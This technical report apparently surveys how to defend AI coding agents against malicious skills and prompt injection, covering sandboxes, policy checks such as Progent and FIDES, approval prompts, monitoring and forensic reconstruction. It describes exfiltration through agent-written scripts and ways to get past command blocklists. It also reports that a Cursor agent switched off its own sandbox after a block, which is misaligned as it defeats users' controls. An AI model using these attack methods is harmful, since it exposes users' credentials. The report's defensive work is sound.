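Data can also leave through the agent's normal output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that process public requests to change software. Meged recovered secrets from Anthropic's workflow without any connection to an attacker's server. In such workflows, one stage approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the command's output by default. A network allowlist can't prevent this leak if publishing the output is part of the agent's job.

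Generated code often needs broad access to do useful work. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software company makandra, provides a stricter configuration for Claude Code. It blocks the user's home folder, then allows the project and several folders of programming tools. It also allows access to every Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole computer, so this exception could undo the other limits on a machine that runs Docker.

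Separate settings for different tasks can reduce the need for exceptions. An agent that writes agendas can work with one folder of notes and no network access, even if the same user's coding agent needs much more. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles, a beta feature of Codex that combines rules for files and domains. A profile can make a project writable but block access to the files inside it that usually hold passwords.

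Sandboxes also have flaws. Forever Security found that web pages or local files could reach the computer through the browsers built into five coding assistants. Cursor and GitHub Copilot had fixes by 29 October 2026, but Codex and VS Code did not. When a command was blocked in Cursor, the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. An outer container or virtual machine that the agent can't reconfigure protects against that behaviour.

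Credentials kept outside the sandbox still depend on the software that guards them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could send credentials to unapproved destinations after a change to a third-party add-on. An attacker could exploit the flaw without escaping the virtual machine. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage from flaws like this, and users can replace them quickly if they leak.

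Even a flawless sandbox lets code damage the files it has permission to change. This is a realistic risk because models may resist it less than data theft, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Codex keeps Git's record of earlier versions read-only, so a sandboxed script can ruin the current files but not the saved history. As a result, saving a new version may require the user's approval. Claude Code lets sandboxed commands save new versions and protects only parts of Git's folder, so its users have more reason to keep a backup elsewhere. Users of either product can have the agent work on a copy and review the changes before accepting them.

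## Checking each action against a policy before it runs

A policy check applies a rule to each action the model proposes before the action runs, so it can allow an upload of the user's agenda and block an upload of the user's passwords. A sandbox that permits uploads to the same service would let both through. In a payload-less attack, the payload already exists when the check happens but hasn't done any harm.

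In the agenda example, the check happens between the fourth and fifth steps. By then, the framework has the script, the user's request and a record of the agent's earlier actions. *Agentao* (2026) describes a framework that decides whether to allow a call, refuse it or ask the user, based on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy.

The decision to allow or block an action can depend on the code itself, the tool's name and arguments, where the data came from, or a review by a person or another model.

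### Scanning newly written code

The static methods that had no code to examine in SKILL.md can examine the script, and data-flow analysis now has variables to follow. Only hash matching still fails, because nobody has seen this script before. The scanners that missed every skill without a payload caught most skills with code snippets, so they might also catch scripts that agents write from prose. But Liu and colleagues measured the scanners' detection rates only on packages.

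Researchers have mostly neglected this check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, only one of which is on static analysis of code that agents write.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about agents' actions. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, an attempt to run Python triggers the rule. If the code contacts a website outside an approved list and also outputs what it receives, the agent must ask the user before continuing.

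The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts (79%). In two categories, the agent didn't write the faulty code the request called for. Without those categories, the rate is 91%, which fits the published claim of more than 90%. The rules flagged all 14 programs that posted sensitive files online and all 21 that installed untrusted software.

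These rates are probably higher than a defender would see, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks. They also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. They didn't test the rules on ordinary programming tasks, so the false-positive rate is unknown, as is the number of tasks the rules would keep the agent from completing. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. They missed some of it because o1 had listed only the sensitive files that appeared in its examples. Checking the conditions added little delay, taking about 3 milliseconds compared with the agent's average of 25 seconds.

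AgentSpec's example rule looks for two behaviours in the same program without checking whether data passes between them. Data-flow analysis would be more precise, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it can miss data that moves between scripts. One script might save the summary to a file and a later script send the file, or the data might pass through the model's context. If the script is only a loader, a scan can flag the download but can't examine code that is still on a server.

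The framework must also run exactly the text it checked. If it scans a saved script and then runs the file, another program could change the file in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

### Rules on tool names and arguments

A framework can also block commands that appear on a list of forbidden ones. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an extension that compares every shell command with such a list. However, a command that isn't on the list can have the same effect as one that is. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 real lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

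An allowlist of tool calls is safer, but somebody has to write one for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the user's request and write rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A fixed procedure then checks every call against the rules.

Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own Slack account, so after reading it, the model proposes rules for reading emails and sending Slack messages. If one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent can still post the summary.

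An attacker could try to make the model add a rule for sending email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent can lose permissions automatically but needs approval to gain any. A solver for logical formulas makes the comparison, so persuasive text in an email can't influence it.

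Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion on AgentDojo fell slightly when there was no attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to Progent's figures as cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%.

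The 1.0% rate comes from a setting that approved every new permission automatically. Comparing policies therefore blocked nothing, and the result mainly shows that the policy-writing model rarely proposed a harmful rule. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

Neither benchmark used malicious skills, but Progent's design is fairly well suited to stopping them. A policy written from the request for an agenda would not need to allow uploads. If the skill's text led the model to propose an upload, Progent would treat it as an expansion of the policy and request approval. However, Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions required for the user's task, so an agenda skill that damages the agenda itself would pass the check.

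A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss a harmful sequence, such as reading a password file and later uploading a report. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes checks that use the history of earlier calls to detect such sequences.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that this answer can still be wrong. Rashidi found that all the enforcement methods in the survey assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a useful safeguard in which the owner of the data sets the maximum permissions and the agent's developer can only reduce them. A skill's author should have no more power than that developer.

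### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow rules restrict where data can go, whichever tools handle it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that attaches two labels to its data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. As in SCS, combined data is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Only people who could read every input may read the combined data.

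Suppose that the user and the team may read the meeting notes, but only the user may read the settings:

readers(notes) = {user, team}

readers(settings) = {user}

readers(notes + settings) = {user, team} ∩ {user} = {user}

An agenda made from the notes can go to the team's calendar unless it also contains a summary of the settings. Any text that the model writes after reading the settings inherits their label, so FIDES doesn't need to recognise a password in it. The label remains even if the model rewords the summary, whereas a tracker that searches for markers could miss the reworded text.

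Two rules use these labels. The trust rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and the action's arguments depend on trusted data alone. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Reading one untrusted email would make the agent's whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A quarantined model without tools can read the email and answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it contains a meeting request.

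Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent in AgentDojo and none on FIDES with its rules on. The ordinary agent also stopped every attack when it had the same labels and rules, but it completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
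|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, but the total loss was still about 34 percentage points. FIDES did worst on travel, where the rules rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o used the variables badly. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

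CaMeL, a related design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a privileged model plans the task and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, records permissions with each value, and checks a policy before each tool call. A hostile email can change a value but can't add a step to the plan. Singh and Srinivasa cite a 77% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

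The privileged model must write its plan without seeing any results, which makes CaMeL harder to use outside structured tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that click through graphical programs, where it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They left out CaMeL's data policies and showed that an attacker could then steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan, for instance by showing it a fake cookie notice. The approach is better suited to websites with structured interfaces. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), 616 of 627 runs finished without showing any website content to a model after the program was ready.

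Label tracking also has general limits. FIDES blocks direct transfers of data, but an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until nearly all data is restricted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reduces this problem by giving a language model the outgoing text and the private records the agent has read, and asking whether the text reveals any of them. This lets more harmless messages through, but the result again depends on a model's judgement. The tool in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) detects flows better than FIDES by also tracking how data influences the agent's decisions, but it works offline, so it can't stop an action.

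### Whether to trust the skill's text

FIDES and CaMeL protect a trusted plan from untrusted data, but a skill is meant to shape the plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which extends FIDES, explicitly excludes attacks that place malicious instructions in a trusted source. The reported zero attack rates therefore don't apply to a malicious skill that the framework trusts.

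Labelling SKILL.md as untrusted doesn't solve the problem, because once the model had read it, every consequential action would violate the trust rule, including those the user wanted. Many of FIDES's banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a skill works, and the rules blocked most of these tasks, as intended.

If the framework labels SKILL.md as trusted, the confidentiality rule becomes the main protection. But Kolluri and colleagues' policy allows an upload that satisfies either the trust rule or the confidentiality rule, on the assumption that a trusted request to release data is deliberate, so the canary upload would pass. A defender who uses skills should require every upload of secrets to satisfy the confidentiality rule. This stricter policy would block the canary upload whether or not the framework trusted the skill, because the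 test address isn't among the permitted readers of the settings.

CaMeL involves the same choice. Its privileged model can't use a skill without reading it, but if it reads the malicious skill, it may write the upload into its plan.

### Approval by a person or another model

Many coding agents ask the user about actions they can't approve automatically. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for others, according to Kolluri and colleagues. The user knows what they meant to request, which a fixed rule can't take into account. But when an approval prompt shows only a long script, the user has to review the code themselves, and repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them.

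Labels can reduce the number of prompts, because the agent needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. Kolluri and colleagues measured this with o3-mini on AgentDojo. Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning and tries to avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed across the benchmark | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
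| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES's loss in completed tasks looks smaller in this comparison than in the earlier table, because an ordinary agent that must wait for approval also completes few tasks alone. The study simulated a person who always decided correctly, so it counts approval prompts but doesn't measure fatigue.

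Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But endorsing a skill's SKILL.md would be a mistake, because it would make all the instructions in it trusted, much as installation does now, and the user would be no better able to predict the code the model writes. Prudentia has no such shortcut for releasing private data, because Kolluri and colleagues think that decision depends too much on the situation.

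An approval also has to come before the action. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. One could let the project's code run, and the other could leak API keys.

A classifier or language model can review actions without tiring, but it also makes mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested three classifiers that look for planted instructions in tool results. All three performed poorly on AgentDojo, with many missed attacks and many false alarms. These classifiers examined incoming text, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge a proposed script.

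Using a full language model for each decision also takes time. *NOMOS* (2026) found that a checker that reads the whole conversation before each action that changes data increased the average running time by 74%, while a fixed rule took microseconds. In one experiment, Singh and Srinivasa could not score 12 of 80 runs because the reviewing model returned errors. A framework should refuse an action when the reviewing model fails, because otherwise an attacker could benefit from causing the failure.

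A reviewing model is easier to protect if it doesn't read the text that justifies the skill's instructions. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to extract facts, such as whether an address came from the user or from an email, and then applies fixed rules to decide whether to allow the action.

### One rule applied to the agenda skill

A simple rule for the canary example could forbid the agent from sending data from the settings to an address that the user didn't name:

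```
before each action:
    if the action sends data to an address
    and any of the data came from the settings
    and the user did not name the address:
        block the action
    otherwise:
        allow the action
```

The table applies the rule to a detailed log of the agent's actions, with the script's operations on separate rows.

| Logged action | Uses data from the settings | Sends data to an address | Decision |
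|---|---|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | No | No | Allow |
| Write the agenda | No | No | Allow |
| Script reads the settings | Yes | No | Allow |
| Script writes a summary | Yes | No | Allow |
| Script sends the summary to the test address | Yes | Yes, and the user didn't name it | Block |

The user gets the agenda, and the listening program never receives the canary.

The rule also blocks an upload by a legitimate agenda skill that a company has written for its employees. The skill sends the computer's language and operating system version to the company's support team, which uses them to fix formatting faults. The employees have agreed to this, but none of them mentions the support team's address when asking for an agenda.

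The two logs contain the same sequence: read the settings, summarise them, and send the summary to an address that isn't in the request. The skill's explanation can't settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues' prose-only skill also presented its upload as routine telemetry. The difference is that the employees agreed to one of the uploads. The rule therefore needs a record of that agreement, and its third condition should become:

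```
    and the user has not approved sending this data to this address
```

This version also fixes a mistake in the original rule. If the user asks the agent to put the agenda in the team's calendar, the user has named the calendar's address, so the original rule would let the agent send the settings there too. The revised rule requires approval for the particular data as well as the address. For the company's skill, the approval should cover the language and the operating system version rather than "the settings", which might include a password.

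The record of approvals must come from the user or from settings that only the user or the company can change. NOMOS excludes the model's own claims from the facts its rules use, but accepts tool results. Tool results should not count as evidence of approval, because SKILL.md often arrives as one, and a malicious author could write in it that the user has already agreed.

If no approval exists, the framework can prompt the user with a question that names the data and the recipient. In the canary example, the user would see that a request for an agenda had led to an attempt to send a password to an unfamiliar address. This question is much easier to answer than whether to run a twenty-line script. Some false alarms will remain, since agents also take harmless actions that nobody requested. Rashidi cites a study that found such actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

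### When one tool call contains a whole program

The rule is harder to enforce than it looks from the detailed log, because the agent makes one call to the shell and the script's three operations happen inside it. The framework can approve or refuse the call, but it can't stop the script halfway through. The checks have different information about that call.

| Check | What it can use |
|---|---|
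| Rule on the tool's name | The agent wants to use the shell |
| Rule on the arguments | The text of the script |
| Labels on tool calls | The labels of the text that led the model to write the script, but not a record of which files the script will open |
| Sandbox | The files and connections the script tries to open, but usually not whether the user agreed |

A policy that allows the shell without restricting its arguments in effect allows every program the model can write. Labels alone don't solve this. FIDES assumes that a tool's result may depend on anything the tool can read. For a shell, that could be every file the user can open, so a strict policy would have to treat each script's output as secret and each network connection as a possible leak.

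One solution is to run the model's code in an interpreter that offers only approved functions. CaMeL runs its plans this way, so it can check each operation separately. Coding agents rarely can, because they need ordinary compilers, test programs and software libraries. For them, the operating system has to limit what the script can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* makes the same point about confinement, which covers routes that checks on tool calls may miss.

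A framework can combine the two by denying scripts any network access and giving the agent a separate upload tool. To send data, the agent must make a tool call that specifies the data and the address, and the framework can apply the revised rule to that call. Singh and Srinivasa tested this arrangement with an agent that had to send a status report to an approved service. The agent also received planted instructions to include a secret.

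With only a restrictive sandbox, there was no observed harm, but the agent couldn't upload legitimate reports, so it completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. An upload tool that checked only the destination address allowed those uploads but also sent out secrets. Blocking uploads that contained a complete line from a sensitive file let the agent complete all the harmless tasks, but two attacks succeeded by sending only part of a line.

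The researchers then allowed only a report with exactly the expected contents. This blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When the check ignored such differences, it accepted both harmless reports and still blocked the attacks. That last experiment had only four runs, all with the same small model, so it shows that the approach can work but not how reliably.

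Describing the permitted contents exactly works better for a status report than for free text such as an agenda. For free text, the upload tool would need labels showing which files the text came from. The framework could supply these labels by running the agenda script in a sandbox that can read the meeting notes but not the settings. The script's output couldn't then contain anything from the settings, so it could go to the team's calendar.

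## Monitoring agents in use and reconstructing an attack

Monitoring can reveal an attack that the sandbox and policy checks let through, and its records may contain the only copy of the code the model wrote. Dmitry Galov of the security company Kaspersky told TechCentral that behavioural analysis is key to catching AI malware when its code runs. This is difficult because agents performing legitimate tasks often behave like malware.

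### Why an attack looks like ordinary work

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for behaviour typical of intruders. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from Sophos, describes how Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered rules that Sophos had written for human attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sophos examined a week of Windows data from June 2026. The agents had decrypted browser credentials, listed the contents of the Windows credential store, downloaded files with built-in system tools and written to the startup folder, often during ordinary work.

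A company could stop these alerts by exempting its approved agents, but it would then miss payload-less attacks, because an approved agent starts the malicious script. Elastic, another security company, describes a Mac on which shells started by Claude Code logged in to a temporary address, collected data from an application, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program that starts automatically. The parent program carried its maker's signature, but the activity of the programs it started looked like an intruder's. One of Elastic's ready-made rules therefore gives critical priority to any alert from an AI tool or from a program it started, directly or indirectly. Ordinary software builds and installations can also trigger that rule.

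Tracing an action to the agent doesn't show whether the action was an attack. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), system records correctly traced the action to the agent in all 21 attacks and all 21 matching harmless runs.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks planted in files, web pages or add-on tools. The median malicious session matched the median harmless one on the most informative measures of system activity, and only the extreme sessions differed. Detectors generally did best with both the system calls and the conversation, because each exposed attacks that the other didn't. A session counted as malicious only if the recording contained the attack's effect, so the results don't cover attacks that the monitor failed to record.

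### Joining the conversation to the system's events

The conversation record contains the user's request, the text the agent read, and each tool call with its arguments and result. The system record lists the programs that started, the files they opened, and the connections they made. *AgentTracer* (2026) traces planted instructions through tool calls, but to follow what a script does by itself, it would need system records linked to the call that launched the script.

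*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption, and records system events from the agent and every program descended from it. It links actions to replies using three clues: whether the program descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply reappears in the action. In one test, a planted instruction made an agent send out a system file. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model classified the sequence as inconsistent with the agent's task.

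These clues fail if the agent only schedules an attack to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a job to cron, the Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron starts a malicious program that isn't a descendant of the agent's process. The AgentLoupe tool numbers each chain of model interactions. When a process belonging to a chain writes a file, the tool attaches the chain's number to the file. Any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the number, as do its network connections, so an investigator can trace a connection back to the conversation. The same method linked a command in one session to an AGENTS.md file that an earlier session had altered. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the method numbers unrelated activity or misses a real link.

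*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way, including scripts that exist for only milliseconds and never appear in the framework's own log. It doesn't read the conversation, so an investigator would also need a record of the conversation to trace an attack back to the skill.

A simpler arrangement is to run each session in its own container with its own recorder. This shows which session produced an event, but not which tool call. King and colleagues ran 30 sessions this way, three at a time, and found no event from one session in another's log. They leave agents built into code editors to future work.

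### Detection, false alarms and overhead

Uber has the best-documented monitoring system in daily use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has run for over ten months, has reached more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. Every hour, it reads the records that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on each computer and rebuilds the sessions from them. One language model screens every session and passes doubtful ones to a second model, which can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

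On 302 test tasks, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. It caught only 1 of the 5 attacks that abused permissions the agent already had, a group that resembles many attacks without a payload. Skipping the screening and sending everything to the second model raised detection from about 67% to 80%, with two false alarms and a 29% higher cost.

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, or about 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In real use, analysts judged 49% of the alerts false. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were mostly exposed credentials, so they are weak evidence that ADR would catch a malicious skill.

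In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, a commercial product that connects prompts, skill use and tool calls to the resulting system actions, but only for supported agents. The table compares the published evidence for these systems.

| System | Records it uses | Overhead | Evidence of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model traffic and system events | 0.4% to 4.9% longer tasks | One attack in a case study |
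| AgentLoupe | Model traffic and labelled system events | 4.5% to 8.0% longer tasks | Two attacks in case studies |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | 0.2% to 3.5% | One reconstructed chain, with no test of detection |
| ADR | The agents' own session records | 0.182 seconds per hourly run | 28 of 42 attacks, no false alarms in 260 tasks |
| Falcon Guardian | Agent activity and system events | No figure in the launch announcement | No figure in the launch announcement |

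None of these tests used payload-less skills. The overhead figures also leave out storing and reading the records. King and colleagues captured about 3,500 system events per session, which at Uber's volume would come to 35 million a day.

Monitoring may also be too slow to prevent a leak. A script can finish in under a second, while ADR checks once an hour. Uber found that credentials had often left the company before anyone saw the alert, so it added checks that block prompts containing secrets.

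### The canary in a joined log

Suppose the tester runs the agenda skill with both kinds of monitoring on. This shortened log combines the two records.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.00 | Conversation | Run 7: the user asks for an agenda |
| 10:02:12.40 | Conversation | Run 7, call 1: read SKILL.md, whose hash begins 4c1e |
| 10:02:19.05 | Conversation | Run 7, call 2: run a script in the shell (full text saved) |
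| 10:02:19.12 | System | The agent framework starts process 5120, a shell |
| 10:02:19.14 | System | Process 5120 starts process 5121, Python |
| 10:02:19.21 | System | Process 5121 opens the settings file |
| 10:02:19.26 | System | Process 5121 sends 212 bytes to the test address |
| 10:02:19.28 | System | Process 5121 ends |
| 10:02:19.30 | Conversation | Run 7, call 2: finished without error |

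An investigator who starts from the upload can trace process 5121 back to the shell and then to the framework. The shell started 70 milliseconds after call 2, and the saved script contains the test address, so call 2 almost certainly launched the shell.

The order of events doesn't show which text prompted that call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that logs give a chronology, but tracing dependencies requires a graph. The investigator can search for the test address in everything the model had read. It appears in SKILL.md but not in the user's request or the meeting notes, so the skill is the most likely source.

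The log also doesn't record what the 212 bytes contained. The tester knows because the canary reached the listening program, but the victim of a real attack can't inspect the attacker's server. If the script had read a canary from an environment variable instead of a file, the log would contain no file access for it. The investigator should therefore treat every credential that the process could read as exposed.

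### Saving the evidence

The investigator should first cut off the computer's network access and pause the agent. Closing the agent destroys whatever is in its memory, and closing a disposable sandbox may delete its files. Restarting the agent can also destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts. The investigator should also stop any scheduled jobs the agent created, since they can run without it.

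The investigator next looks for the generated code, because it may disappear soonest. Copies may remain in a temporary file, in the memory of a running process or in the arguments of the tool call. OpenClaw's transcript keeps those arguments, so it can preserve a script that has left no file. But if the script was only a loader, the transcript won't contain the program it downloaded, so the investigator has to look for that program on disk or in memory.

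The investigator then needs a copy of everything that could have influenced the model. The table uses the locations that Gruber and Hilgert found in an early 2026 version of OpenClaw.

| Evidence | Where to find it | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | The skills folder; the session index can list each skill's path | Somebody may have changed the file since the attack |
| The model's name and version | The configuration and session records, which also note changes during a session | The provider may later change or withdraw the model |
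| The user's request | The session transcript | If somebody deleted the session, the file remains under a different name |
| The model's context | Scattered across the transcript, memory files and logs | OpenClaw doesn't store the full context |
| The model's reasoning | The transcript, if the provider supplied it | It may be only a summary, and may omit what influenced the model |

An agent with the user's permissions may be able to alter these files. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the runtime log, which uses the same tool-call identifiers. A call that appears only in the log may mean somebody edited the transcript. Copying records to another computer as the agent works is safer. Elastic's security team does this with Claude Code, which can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting logs.

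*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes logging the session, user, model, software version and policy decision for each tool call. If the agent uses skills, each log entry should also include a hash of every loaded SKILL.md. Without the hash, an investigator may find a harmless file in the skills folder and have no way to tell whether the agent had used an earlier, malicious version.

Some investigative tools don't yet work for agents like OpenClaw, where the model chooses what to do next. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) traced eight attacks to the line of application code where malicious data had entered, but its method covers only applications whose code determines the order of steps.

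Revoking credentials shouldn't wait for a complete analysis. Once the agent has stopped, a second person can start cancelling exposed keys with the services that issued them while the investigator continues to save evidence. Deleting a key from the victim's computer doesn't help, because the attacker's copy still works. The services' access logs may show whether anyone has used the stolen keys.

### Searching other machines

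A hash of the generated script is a poor way to find other victims, because the model will probably write the script differently on the next computer. Finding no match therefore doesn't show that other computers are unaffected. The hash of SKILL.md is more useful because it is the same for everyone who installed the same version, but it won't match a version that the author has changed even slightly.

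The investigator should also search for the behaviour. In the canary example, a program descended from an agent opens the settings file and soon afterwards contacts the test address. Extending the search to any unfamiliar address would catch variants of the skill but produce more false alarms. detection.fyi's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* recommends checking the command lines and network connections behind each alert and, for OpenClaw, reviewing the installed skills and conversation history.

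These searches cover only machines that keep such records. The company may not know about every agent its employees use, and an agent that ran briefly can be hard to find later. The main tests in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) favoured detection through network activity because each scan ran seconds after the agent started, while the computer still had a record of the address the agent had looked up.

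### What a replay can establish

To replay the attack, an investigator gives the same request and skill to the same model in an isolated environment, with canaries in place of secrets. The model may still write different code or none. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes made OpenClaw create a scheduled job and sometimes made it edit a text file. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model's output, small changes in its context and changing responses from outside services. Because OpenClaw doesn't save the full context, an investigator can't remove all of these differences.

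A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the skill is harmless, like a single clean test run before installation. Repeated replays are better for testing what caused the attack. The investigator could run the agenda skill ten times as written and ten times without the sentence about settings. If the canary arrived in eight of the first ten runs and in none of the others, that sentence would be the likely cause. The replays still wouldn't show which code ran on the victim's computer, so they can't replace the saved script.

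### The privacy cost of recording conversations

A full record of an agent's work can include private messages, unpublished source code and any password that a user pastes into a request. Tools that read model traffic, such as AgentSight and AgentLoupe, capture this material even when nothing suspicious has happened. The stored records also become a target, since one break-in could expose many employees' conversations.

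Uber keeps its records, including employees' conversations, for 13 months. It reduces the exposure by removing the secrets its software detects, encrypting the data in transit and giving access only to security staff. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

Collecting less makes attacks harder to reconstruct. Cai and colleagues note that developers often disable complete logging because it adds overhead and raises privacy concerns. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends balancing monitoring against limits on collection, access and retention. A company could keep process and network events for months but delete conversations after a few weeks unless they are needed to investigate an alert. Investigators who discover an attack after the deletion might still trace it to the agent, but probably not to the sentence in the skill that caused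 it.

Removing secrets from the logs makes it harder for an investigator to tell which credentials to revoke. The logging software can instead replace each secret with a fixed label, such as "calendar key 2".
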